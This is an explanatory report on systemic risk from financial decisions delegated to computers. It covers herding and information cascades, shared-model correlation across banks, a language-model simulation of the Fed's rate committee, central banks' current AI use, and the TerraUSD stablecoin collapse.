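# Financial decisions delegated to computers: central banks, herding and systemic risk

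## What it means to hand financial decisions to computers, and how herding arises

Delegating a financial decision to a computer means letting a computer system choose an interest rate, a loan, a trade or a withdrawal, or accepting its recommendation without real human review. The practice predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. Large investors were already selling shares by formula in the 1980s, and after 2000 algorithms took over much of the trading on the big exchanges. Economists and regulators have two worries about it. A system may be wrong, causing a loss for the institution that relied on it. And if many institutions adopt similar systems, their decisions may become similar too, so that a mistake one bank could have absorbed happens at all of them on the same day. This second worry is about systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no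 longer serve the economy.

### Who decides what

A central bank's best-known decision is where to set the interest rate. At the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, a committee meets about eight times a year to set the rate that governs very short-term borrowing, usually changing it in steps of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). A central bank also lends in emergencies. A bank that is sound but short of cash can borrow from it against collateral, and officials may have only hours to judge whether the bank is sound and what the collateral is worth. Many central banks also supervise banks by inspecting their books and setting minimum levels for the cash and shareholders' money that each bank must hold.

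Commercial banks decide whom to lend to and on what terms, including whether to renew loans to one another. Investment funds decide what to hold, how much to borrow and when to sell. Depositors and fund investors, many of them institutions themselves, decide when to take their money out. Delegating a central bank's decisions carries a different risk. A currency has one central bank, so a bad rule there affects everyone without any herding, though the committee can correct a rate at its next meeting. Private decisions are small and numerous, and they endanger the system mainly when many of them are alike. They are also harder to undo, since nobody can take back a sale in a falling market.

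### Degrees of delegation

A bank considering a business loan can delegate the decision to a computer to four degrees. As a source of information, the computer gathers the applicant's accounts and payment history, and a loan officer forms a view. As an adviser, it recommends approval or refusal, and the officer weighs that against what else she knows. As a decision-maker under review, it approves or refuses the loan, and a person can review and reverse the decision. As sole decision-maker, it handles every case without anyone checking individual decisions; people set targets and limits beforehand and read the results afterwards. The same scale applies to a committee that sets interest rates. Its staff can report the output of a policy rule, a formula that calculates a rate from data such as inflation, as one item in a briefing. The committee can also treat that output as the default, so that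 a member who wants a different rate must argue for it. In principle, it could simply adopt the rate the formula produces.

An officer who has two minutes per file and accepts 499 of 500 recommendations may be making the decisions only on paper, although the acceptance rate alone proves little, since the recommendations may be good. American bank supervisors offered a more useful test in their 2011 guidance on models, which is the starting point for *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). People who challenge a model need the competence to find its flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to act on what they find. If any of these is missing, the review is worth very little and the bank has delegated the decision, even if the computer is formally only an adviser.

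The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2025 that asset managers use AI mainly to support decisions that people make, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026). The AI they use includes language models, which are trained on text and generate text in response to a prompt. But the paper also lists excessive trust among the features of AI that could amplify a crisis, because users who blindly follow a model's output end up holding the same positions.

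### Three ways of acting alike

Suppose that five funds sell the same corporate bond on the same morning. One may have sold first and the others followed because they saw it sell. This is behavioural herding, in which institutions copy one another's trades. Or the funds may have sold without watching each other, because they all use the same credit model and it lowered its assessment of the bond's issuer overnight. This is correlated behaviour, which needs only shared models, data or rules. The funds may also have bought that model years earlier because their competitors had, perhaps partly to protect their reputations. Taking up a technology because others have done so is adoption herding.

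Trading records alone are not enough to distinguish imitation from a shared reaction to news. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticized the empirical research on herding at the time for looking for clusters of trades and interpreting them as imitation. The same clusters appear when everyone reacts to a public announcement, and markets should react to real news.

Using the same model does not guarantee similar decisions. Two banks can buy the same model because it is fashionable, then give it different data and instructions, and their loans may have little in common. Variety is the obvious remedy for a monoculture, the dependence of many institutions on the same model, data or supplier. But Nagaraj and Lee show in a mathematical model that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves with limited human direction, can move together without sharing a model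 if they defer to one another more heavily under stress, and buying from different suppliers does not address that deference.

### An information cascade in numbers

Rational people who each have some evidence of their own can end up ignoring it and copying those who chose before them. Economists call this an information cascade. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed independently how it happens.

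Banerjee illustrates herding with two neighbouring restaurants and a hundred diners. Going by reputation, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can infer his tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on reputation and also goes to A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the person behind her learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All hundred eat at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

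The same logic applies to funds that decide one after another whether to adopt a new trading system. Let the system be equally likely to be better or worse than what they have. Each fund runs a private trial that points the right way 70% of the time, and each sees what earlier funds chose but not how their trials went. When the evidence balances exactly, a fund goes by its own trial. (This is Banerjee's rule for ties, which he chose because it keeps herding low; the rest of the set-up follows the simple example of Bikhchandani and colleagues.)

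Fund 1 adopts if its trial is favourable, so Fund 2 can infer the result from Fund 1's choice. If Fund 2's own trial is unfavourable, the two results cancel and it follows its own, so the choices of Funds 1 and 2 reveal both trials. If both adopt, Fund 3 knows of two favourable trials. Even if its own is unfavourable, the count is two against one, which puts the chance that the system is better at 70%, and it adopts. Fund 4 therefore learns nothing from Fund 3's choice and faces the same problem, as does every later fund. A lead of two favourable trials is enough to make them all adopt, whatever their own trials show. If Funds 1 and 2 disagree, their trials cancel out and Fund 3 is in the same position as Fund 1 was.

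How often does the herd go wrong? The first two trials both mislead with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both point the right way with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 42% of cases they split and the next pair starts over. So when a cascade does form, it is the wrong one with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%.

It also forms quickly: in 58% of cases after two funds, in 82% after four and in about 99% after ten.

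Each later fund is right to follow the earlier ones, because following gives an error rate of 16%, compared with 30% for a fund that relies on its own trial. But following wastes information that the funds could have pooled. If 25 funds published their trials and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and adding more funds would push that towards zero. In the cascade, the error rate stays at 16% even with a thousand funds, because about 998 of the trials never influence any fund's decision.

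Small changes in the set-up can change the result considerably. In their original example, Bikhchandani and colleagues let an undecided person toss a coin, and at 70% accuracy their formula gives a wrong cascade about 25% of the time. Under this rule, Fund 2 sometimes adopts because of a coin toss, and Fund 3 cannot tell that from a favourable trial. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note that a slightly overconfident person, who follows her own evidence when others would toss a coin, improves the decisions of everyone after her.

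They also work out the case that seems closest to finance, in which the first mover is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. If Fund 1's trial is right 71% of the time and Fund 2's is right 70% of the time, Fund 2 defers to Fund 1 at once, and so do all the others. The whole sector then acts on a single trial and errs 29% of the time instead of 16%. Slightly better research at the institution everyone watches therefore makes the group's decisions worse. The survey notes that judges of the ancient Sanhedrin voted from least to most senior, which guards against this problem.

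Cascades are also fragile. A thousand adoptions rest on only two pieces of evidence, though they look like a thousand. If someone publishes an unfavourable trial, the lead shrinks from two to one, the next fund's own result can again affect its decision, and later funds may decide against adopting.

This set-up suits adoption decisions better than market trading. A yes-or-no choice hides most of what the chooser knew, whereas people who can choose any amount usually adjust it slightly to reflect their private evidence, and observers can learn from the adjustment. Markets also have prices, and if early buyers have pushed the price up, a later buyer pays for their good news, so her own doubts matter again. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, grants that one might expect prices to remove the tendency to herd, but reviews theories in which cascades arise in financial markets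 anyway. Bikhchandani and colleagues report field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed others' incorrect choices against their own signals.

### Ten banks and one model

Banks can behave in correlated ways without copying one another, and a simple calculation shows how this affects risk. In this example, ten banks each make a certain kind of error, such as badly underpricing a class of loans, 5% of the time. They either use separate models and err independently, or share one model and err together. A further column assumes that the shared model is better and errs only 2% of the time.

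| | Ten separate models, 5% error | One shared model, 5% error | One shared model, 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks in error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that no bank errs | 60% | 95% | 98% |
| Chance that three or more err | 1.2% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten err | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% | 2% |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference between the first two columns and would prefer the last, because every bank there makes better decisions. Yet the chance that all ten fail together rises from practically nothing in the first column to one in fifty in the last.

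Whether sharing a model makes the system more fragile depends on how many bank errors the system can absorb. If a single bank's error did serious public harm, a shared model would be safer, because it cuts the chance of any error from 40% to 5%. If the system can absorb one or two errors but not three, separate models are safer, even if the shared model is better than any of them. Most people who worry about monoculture assume the second case, which is reasonable because banks hold capital to survive isolated losses.

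Human review reduces the risk of banks erring together, though less than one might hope. If each of the ten banks independently checks the shared model's output and catches half of its errors, the chance that all ten err falls from 5% to about one in 20,000. But the chance that three or more err falls only from 5% to 4.7%. Reviewers would have to catch about nine errors in ten to reduce that chance to 0.35%, clearly below the 1.2% for separate models, and they would have to do so without tending to miss the same errors.

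Real cases lie between fully independent agents and identical ones. Nagaraj and Lee simulated one such case with a fleet of AI agents and asked how large a buffer each would need against a one-in-a-hundred loss. A single agent needed $2,245. Pooling across 256 agents cut this to $153 each when the agents were independent, but only to $782, about five times as much, when they shared an underlying model. They stress that the parameters are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated them from real deployments. With other parameters, there should still be a point past which adding more agents on the same model no longer spreads the risk.

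### Prices, borrowed money and runs

In a market, an error also causes losses for others, and none of these sums includes them. If ten banks wrongly sell the same bond, its price drops, and an eleventh bank that holds the bond loses money too, even though it made no error.

Leverage, which means borrowing to buy more assets, makes this worse. A fund with 10 million of its own and 90 million borrowed holds assets of 100 million. If prices fall 5%, its assets are worth 95 million and it has lost half its capital, leaving 5 million. To get back to a ratio of assets to capital of ten to one, it must sell 45 million of assets, nearly half of what it has, and those sales lower the price for the next fund.

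How far the price falls depends on liquidity, which is how easily a holder can sell an asset without moving its price. Many institutions promise their customers cash on demand but invest the money in assets that are slow to sell. Cecchetti and colleagues count this mismatch among the main sources of systemic risk, along with leverage, common exposures, complex links between institutions and services with too few suppliers. Similar AI models affect several of these sources. They give institutions the same exposures and the same reactions to a shock, and if users discover that a model is malfunctioning, they may all close their positions at once.

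Reactions like these reinforce each other through strategic complementarity, where one party gains more from an action the more others take it. Selling early is the standard example, because late sellers get a worse price. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, describe financial institutions as maximising profit on condition that they do not go bankrupt. Institutions pursue profit in quiet times, but under stress they put survival first, hoard cash, and gain by acting fast and strongly before the others do.

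A run is a rush to withdraw or sell in which each party acts because it expects others to. Unlike in a cascade, where earlier choices give people information about what is true, others' actions in a run change which choice is best. A depositor who is certain that her bank is sound may still withdraw, because enough withdrawals would make it fail.

Better information does not necessarily prevent this. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, more accurate private information leaves the threshold for a crisis unchanged but makes investors behave more uniformly on either side of it. Fewer withdraw needlessly when the system is strong enough, and the run is more complete when it is not. If the information investors have in common is precise enough relative to what each knows privately, they can coordinate on it, and the same economic conditions can then support either calm or a run. The two economists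 expect AI systems to lean towards common information because the systems draw on similar data and have similar designs, but this is an assumption of their argument rather than a measured result.

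## An interest-rate committee made of language models

Economists wanted to take monetary policy decisions away from committees long before computers could take part in a discussion. In 1960 Milton Friedman, a well-known critic of the Federal Reserve, proposed that it increase the money supply by a fixed percentage every year, between 3% and 5%, whatever the state of the economy. He argued that monetary policy works with long and unpredictable delays, so officials who try to steer the economy often destabilise it.

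John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, published a more flexible policy rule in 1993. It calculates an interest rate from inflation and output, with everything in percent:

rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the neutral real rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The second is the inflation target. The output gap is how far output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% above that level, the rule sets the interest rate at 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6%. Each extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

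With a published formula, anyone can predict and check the rate, and a president who wants lower rates before an election has no official to pressure. *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a current version of this argument. It warns that officials may use AI to justify more discretion. Credible estimates of how much AI will raise productivity differ by a factor of about ten, so a committee that sets rates by one of them is largely choosing the result.

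One argument for discretion is that nobody can observe two of the Taylor rule's inputs, the neutral rate and the output gap. Taylor used 2% for the neutral real rate, but many economists have since put it nearer 0.5%, and that change alone lowers the prescribed rate in the example from 6% to 4.5%. Friedman's rule needs a stable link between money and spending, which broke down in the 1980s, soon after several central banks had begun to rely on it. Neither formula covers a pandemic or a collapsing bank. In practice, central banks consult the rules and then decide for themselves.

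### Twelve members and one model

Language models allow a computer to exercise the discretion, a form of delegation that neither side of this debate had in mind. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) built a working example in *FOMC In Silico*. The Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has twelve voting members: seven governors in Washington and five presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The paper simulates all of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is much less capable than those of 2026.

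Each simulated member receives the same packet of data on growth, inflation, jobs and markets. For past meetings, the packet contains the figures available at the time, before later revisions, and the previous rate and policy statement. For current meetings, the system also collects news and speeches and writes its own version of the Beige Book, the Fed's report on economic conditions in its twelve districts.

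Each member also has a persona, a written description based on the real person's career, speeches and policy leanings. The persona for Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, includes a strong dislike of inflation and a belief that AI-driven productivity justifies lower rates. GPT-4o uses the packet and the persona to produce a preferred rate, a confidence score and an explanation.

The chair then opens the meeting by naming the main difficulty, such as high inflation in a weakening job market, without suggesting a rate. In the first round the members discuss only the economy, and the most junior speak first so that they do not defer to their seniors. After each statement the listeners adjust their preferred rates, and the less confident ones adjust more. In the second round the members say which rate they now favour.

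The chair proposes a single rate, hears who is uncomfortable with it and may revise it before the vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates. Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members vote against the chair about as often as real members do, which is 4% to 8% of the time. They also fed the members' opening opinions into a mathematical voting model without conversation, to find out what the discussion adds.

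### How well it predicts the Fed

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation on all 218 FOMC meetings from February 2000 to June 2026 and compared the simulated rate with the Fed's. The errors below are average absolute differences between the two rates, in basis points.

| | Error, all 218 meetings | Error, 74 meetings with a rate change | Right direction, those 74 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 | 92% |
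| Same opinions, mechanical voting | 7.5 | 13.6 | 91% |
| Always predicting no change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor-type rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 66% |

The simulation did best at the meetings where the Fed changed rates, which matter most. At the other 144 meetings, its average error works out to about 6 basis points, while a forecast of no change was right by definition. The rule's poor score shows that it predicts the Fed badly, but not that it would have set worse rates.

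Discussion increased agreement but did not improve the forecasts. Mechanical voting on the same opinions did slightly better overall. Removing either the first round or the chair's opening raised dissent by roughly 40% and barely changed accuracy.

GPT-4o's training data included a great deal of text about past Fed decisions, so the simulation might be reproducing them from memory. When asked directly and given no data, the model gave the correct rate change for 97.2% of the meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair give two reasons to think the simulation does not depend on this memory. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. Its error was also similar for meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023 (8.2 basis points over 196 meetings) and after (9.1 over 22).

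The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed cut rates by a total of 1.75 percentage points over those 22 meetings and never raised them, so a forecast of no change would have missed by an average of 8.0 basis points, less than the simulation did. Over the earlier 196 meetings, the same forecast would have missed by about 13. The simulation therefore loses its advantage over a no-change forecast in the meetings it could not have remembered. This does not prove that memory explains the earlier success, since 22 meetings is a small sample and the timing of small cuts is hard to predict. But it leaves little evidence that the simulation can forecast decisions it has not read about.

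Forecasts made in advance would settle the question, but there are very few so far. In April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a rate cut at the April meeting and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. They attribute the errors to an unfinished version of the system, and the corrected version gets both decisions right in retrospect. Their formal record of advance forecasts began only in July 2026.

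The simulation's largest errors came when the Fed acted drastically. On 15 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Fed cut its rate by one point to near zero, while the simulated committee cut by about a third of a point. In 2022 the Fed raised rates by 0.75 points at four meetings in a row. The paper describes the simulation's response as half-point steps, but the rates it lists imply rises of between 0.2 and 0.4 points each time, or about 1.2 points in total compared with the Fed's 3. At each of those meetings, the simulation started from the higher rate the real Fed had already set.

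### Four new members and a president's demand

Kazinnik and Sinclair also changed the committee to see what affects its decisions. In one experiment, the economy shrinks while inflation stays above 3%, so the Fed's two goals, stable prices and high employment, conflict. The researchers replaced four of the twelve members with former policymakers known as hawks, who worry more about inflation, or doves, who worry more about jobs. After four meetings, the rate was 4.06% with the extra hawks, 2.96% with the unchanged committee and 2.38% with the extra doves.

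The two altered committees ended up 168 basis points apart, by far the largest effect in the paper. Replacing the chair moved the rate by about 2 basis points. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the 168 points accumulated over four meetings, while the chair's effect is an average for single meetings. At the first meeting, the new hawks and the new doves differed by 37 points.

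If a committee like this set real rates, whoever wrote the personas would have great power over policy. An engineer could replace four simulated members by editing four descriptions, whereas a president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a governor. Even honest descriptions of the same person can differ, and the simulated member's views may differ with them. In an earlier version of the simulation, the Warsh character sided with the doves, but in a later one, with a fuller biography, he preferred to leave rates unchanged.

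In another experiment, the president demands a rate one percentage point below the current one. When only the chair knows about the demand and proposes that rate, nearly all the other members vote against it, the committee uses the median instead, and the outcome hardly changes. When the president makes the demand publicly, the rate falls by about 10 basis points, even though the members have learned nothing new about the economy. A public demand for a one-point increase raises the rate by a similar amount.

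A voting rule can protect against a captured chair, but not against a message that shifts every member's opinion. Part of the effect may arise because language models tend to drift towards numbers in their prompts. Attributing the same number to somebody without authority would help to separate this tendency from deference to a president. Either explanation would be a problem for a real system, because anyone who could get a number into the members' briefing could move the rate.

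### From imitating a committee to replacing one

Kazinnik and Sinclair told a conference at the European Central Bank in March 2026 that AI agents could help economists study how policy is made, and said explicitly that the agents were not meant to replace policymakers. Their results are still the closest available to a test of delegating the rate decision, though they fall short of one in several ways.

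Before each meeting, the researchers reset the simulation to the Fed's actual rate, statement and membership, so its errors didn't carry over to the next meeting. They also ran it without resets, using each simulated decision as the starting point for the next. Holm-Hadulla (2026), reviewing the March version of the paper for the conference in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, noted that accuracy was much lower without resets. Errors jumped when policy changed direction, although the simulated committee still tracked the Fed better than a Taylor rule for most of the period. The simulation without resets also had poorer data. In both simulations, the economic figures came from a history shaped by the real Fed's decisions, so a wrong rate never led to higher inflation or lost jobs.

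The backtest also scores the simulated committee on how closely it matches the Fed, so repeating the Fed's mistakes improves its score. In January 2022, with American inflation at about 7%, the simulated committee raised rates by 0.3 percentage points. The Fed waited until March, which many economists now think was too late. The backtest counts the January rise as one of the simulation's twelve largest errors.

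The committee's members have different personas but share one underlying model, so all twelve probably share any error GPT-4o makes about the economy. Holm-Hadulla, who works on monetary policy at the ECB, pointed out that they also receive the same material. Real policymakers follow different news sources, and research he cites finds that these sources shape beliefs even among professionals. He also objected that the members vote only on the level of the rate. Central banks decide at the same time how to explain their decision, what to signal about the future and whether to buy bonds, and when a committee makes several such choices together, it may have no median position to adopt.

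The findings also depend on details of the design. In the March version, discussion made the forecasts 29% more accurate than mechanical voting did, but by July mechanical voting was slightly ahead. This reversal suggests that Kazinnik and Sinclair were right to list sensitivity to prompt wording and model choice among the limitations in March.

### Which decisions suit a computer

In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* (2023), Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, divides a central bank's work by how well AI can do it. AI does best, he argues, where the rules are fixed, the goal is clear and the same situation recurs often. Checking whether banks comply with detailed regulations and running the payment system fit that description. Forecasts and routine advice on interest rates are harder, but AI has a long written record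 to learn from. AI does worst in a financial crisis or a sudden rise in inflation. A central banker may face such an event only once in a career, and officials may have to work out their goals as they go.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, turn this into six questions. Is there enough data? Do the rules stay fixed? Is the objective clear? Can one official decide, or does it take a committee or several authorities? Can anyone assign responsibility when things go wrong? How bad are the consequences of a mistake? Fraud detection does well on nearly all of them. A global financial crisis does badly on all six. Data is scarce, for example, because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43.

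The paper does not score the interest-rate decision, but its criteria seem to divide it into two different tasks. An ordinary meeting has decades of precedent behind it, and the committee can correct a mistake six weeks later. In March 2020 and mid-2022, precedent was a poor guide and mistakes were damaging. The simulated committee did well at routine meetings and fell furthest behind in those two episodes, which fits this division. A central bank cannot simply delegate the routine meetings and keep the others, because somebody first has to notice that a meeting is not routine.

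Danielsson also argues that an AI system cannot be held accountable the way a human official can. Before a person takes office, legislators can ask how she would handle a hypothetical crisis and why. Afterwards they can make her testify, and she can lose her job and reputation if she fails. An AI system loses nothing if it fails, and Danielsson adds that it cannot explain its decisions.

The first part of this argument has weakened. Researchers can now test a simulated committee on thousands of hypothetical crises, far more than any nominee would face, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves recommend such tests. Language models also give reasons when asked, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. The point about sanctions still holds. In a democracy, the official who chose to rely on the system would have to be accountable. She could answer for that choice, but hardly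 for a decision she could not explain.

Both works expect central banks to hand decisions over to AI without choosing to. Junior staff start using it because it saves time, and senior officials find out late. The system gives good advice and people come to trust it. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that it may eventually present one sensible option beside several disastrous ones, leaving an official who cannot follow the analysis with no real choice. By then the institution may depend on the system too much to switch it off.

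### What central banks delegate now

No central bank appears to have let an AI system make a rate decision. The uses that central banks describe in public are support work. Bossone's *Towards a new monetary policy framework for the AI age* lists inflation forecasts, real-time estimates of output and sentiment analysis of speeches and news.

Two Federal Reserve governors have described in speeches how the Fed uses AI. In *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025) mentions writing, research and coding, including the translation of old software into newer languages. In *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, Waller (2026) describes a general-purpose AI platform that all Reserve Bank employees can use. Staff use it to summarise background papers, though Waller's example concerns material unrelated to FOMC meetings. Analysts also use AI tools to extract themes from interviews with businesses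 and community leaders across the country. Waller said that people still make the decisions in these tasks.

Before Kevin Warsh became chair of the Federal Reserve, he built two bots, "Milton" and "Tobin", which drew on the collected works of the economists Milton Friedman and James Tobin, and he asked them about current economic questions, according to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed*. As chair he has encouraged staff to experiment with AI, and he hopes real-time data from retailers and banks will eventually be a better guide than slow government surveys. In June 2026 he announced five task forces, on communications, the balance sheet, data, productivity and jobs, and the inflation framework (Washington Examiner, *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed*, 2026). The one that studies AI's effect on the economy and on future monetary policy should report by the end of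 the year, according to IANS's *US Fed sets up AI task force to guide policy* (2026).

None of this has changed how the Fed sets rates. Axios reported in August that officials were still analysing government statistics and adjusting the target range in the usual way. They raised it in September to between 3.75% and 4%, the first increase in three years, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. The Fed uses AI as a source of information and occasionally as an adviser.

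The Fed has so far adopted AI openly. Waller said that using AI was "not optional" and that the Reserve Banks were writing it into employees' performance goals. The gradual shift that Danielsson describes could still happen, because an official can keep every formal power and still see only what a summary includes. The regional Reserve Banks have long brought their own research and local contacts to the FOMC, and Waller wants to preserve that independence in monetary policy. But if their staffs all prepare with the same AI platform, their analysis could become more uniform, and the real committee could develop the weakness that Holm-Hadulla found in the simulated one. This is an inference, and nobody has published evidence that it is happening.

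### If several central banks used one model

Central banks have already made the same large forecasting error without sharing an AI system. In December 2021 the median Fed policymaker expected inflation of 2.6% in 2022, and it came to nearly 6%. That same month the ECB's staff forecast 3.2% for the euro area in 2022, and the outcome was 8.4%. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022.

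Part of the error was unavoidable, whatever the model, because Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and energy prices soared. But inflation was already well above target in all three economies when the central banks made these forecasts. Their economists had similar training and used similar models, in which inflation tends to return to target because the public expects it to. In this report's terms, this was correlated behaviour, though nobody can say how much of it came from shared ideas and how much from the shared shock.

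Central banks responded to the same global inflation at different times. Brazil began raising rates in March 2021 and Norway in September 2021, while the Fed started in March 2022 and the ECB in July 2022. The early moves gave the other banks a chance to see a different interpretation of the inflation. If all of them had relied on one AI model, their interpretations would probably have varied less, making it less likely that one bank's success would expose the others' mistake.

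Central banks that share a model could still set different rates, because they have different mandates and data. The experiment with hawks and doves also shows how widely a single model's decisions can vary with its instructions. The greater danger is that the banks would share the model's judgements about facts, such as whether a rise in prices will fade by itself. A mistaken judgement would affect every bank that used the model, much as one faulty credit model affects ten lenders at once, but each central bank sets policy for a whole economy.

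Danielsson and Uthemann add that private banks and funds may buy their systems from the same few suppliers. An authority that uses the same system as the firms it supervises may miss the same risks. The problem could also affect monetary policy, though this goes beyond what they claim. Central banks look at market prices to learn what investors expect. If investors form those expectations with the central bank's own model, market prices will seem to confirm the bank's view without adding independent evidence.

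One proposed remedy is for authorities to take advice from several AI suppliers and to avoid the systems that regulated firms use. That helps only if the systems reason differently, but language models from different companies are trained on much the same economic writing. Giving several models the data from 2021 would not reliably show whether they make the same mistake, because any current model has also been trained on text describing what happened to inflation in 2022.

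## TerraUSD, a currency whose supply was set by code

No central bank has let a program run its monetary policy, but a private company built a currency that came close to working that way. TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency with a fixed target value, in this case one US dollar. Terraform Labs, which Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded in 2018, launched it in 2020. By early May 2022 about 18.5 billion TerraUSD were in circulation, and within days they were trading at around ten cents. *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) puts the combined loss in market value of TerraUSD and its companion currency, Luna, at more than $50 billion.

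The issuers of Tether and USDC, two better-known stablecoins, hold cash and short-term debt so they can pay people who want dollars back. Terraform relied instead on a rule in the software of its blockchain, the public ledger that recorded every payment. The rule linked TerraUSD to Luna, whose price was not fixed.

### One dollar's worth of Luna

Anyone could destroy one TerraUSD and receive one dollar's worth of newly created Luna, or destroy one dollar's worth of Luna and receive one new TerraUSD. The design relied on traders seeking profit, rather than a committee, to adjust the supply of TerraUSD through these swaps. The program carried out the swaps at a Luna price that it took from outside exchanges every 30 seconds.

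Suppose TerraUSD slips to 98 cents while Luna costs $80. A trader buys a million TerraUSD for $980,000 and swaps them for Luna. After the normal fee of 0.5%, she receives about 12,400 Luna, worth $995,000, and sells them for a profit of $15,000. Her purchase pushes up the price of TerraUSD, and her swap takes a million TerraUSD out of circulation. Other traders do the same until the gap is too small to cover the fee.

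All this depends on somebody buying the Luna. The rule fixes the value of the new Luna in dollars, so the number of coins depends on the price:

new Luna = dollar value of TerraUSD at par / price of Luna

The table shows the effect of swapping one billion TerraUSD at different Luna prices, ignoring fees. Each row starts with 350 million Luna, roughly the supply before the run.

| Price of Luna | Market value of all Luna | New Luna | Increase in supply |
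|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $21 billion | 17 million | 5% |
| $6 | $2.1 billion | 167 million | 48% |
| $0.60 | $210 million | 1.7 billion | 476% |
| $0.06 | $21 million | 17 billion | 4,762% |

When Luna trades at $60, the market can probably absorb the new coins. At $6, the same swap increases the supply by almost half, which pushes the price down, so swapping the next billion creates even more coins. Anyone who holds Luna and expects this does best to sell before the others. The prices of both currencies then fall together, which traders call a death spiral.

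Dilution alone does not make the spiral inevitable. *Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, compares TerraUSD to a bond that its holders can convert into shares. If investors in Luna had allowed for future swaps when they first priced it, the swaps need not have lowered the price. Judging by discussions on social media, many had valued Luna with little regard to how much TerraUSD was outstanding. Academics had discussed the danger before the collapse, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of stablecoin designs. In a Fortune article (2021), Kwon himself said that Luna "suffers from contractions of the Terra coin".

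### Why people held TerraUSD

TerraUSD's main attraction was the interest it earned in Anchor, a lending scheme on Terraform's blockchain. Anchor paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while similar schemes for other stablecoins paid 2% to 3% in early 2022. Borrowers' payments did not cover this interest. After subsidies, they could borrow for less than depositors earned, and between 20% and 60% of loans went back into Anchor as deposits. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. Terraform and its affiliated foundation topped up Anchor's reserve by swapping Luna for new TerraUSD.

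Terraform also created most of the currency. Liu and colleagues found that 26 accounts carried out 90% of the swaps from Luna into TerraUSD, and that Terraform controlled nearly all of those accounts. In November 2021 two proposals by Kwon raised the supply from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion within days. Although the code set the terms of exchange, people decided how fast the currency grew. The Richmond Fed's *Why Stablecoins Fail* compares the arrangement to a company that issues short-term debt to buy back its own shares, which raises both its share price and its debt.

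### The run of 7 to 13 May 2022

Luna peaked at $119 in early April and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. By 7 May all the Luna in existence was worth only about $4 billion more than all the TerraUSD. Anchor held about 12 billion TerraUSD, and its ten largest depositors had owned 15% to 20% of its deposits since January.

On 7 May two accounts withdrew nearly 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. The first sent its coins to an exchange in batches. The second moved 175 million to another blockchain around noon but did not yet sell them. At 21:44 Terraform took 150 million TerraUSD out of a trading pool on Curve, an exchange that large holders used, for a planned move to a new pool. Four minutes later the first account withdrew its last 85 million and sold them on Curve in a single trade, which pushed the price 0.8% below a dollar. The second account then sold, and the discount widened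 to 2.5%. Terraform's trading bots narrowed it to 0.5%.

TerraUSD stayed close to a dollar through 8 May and most of 9 May, while Terraform and its foundation bought the coin and depositors kept withdrawing. Late on 9 May the market value of Luna fell to that of TerraUSD. Many holders believed that if Luna fell any further, it could no longer cover all the TerraUSD. Withdrawals accelerated and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. A signal that everyone watches can start a run even if it carries little information, and Liu and colleagues point out that a fully rational investor would see nothing special in the two values being equal.

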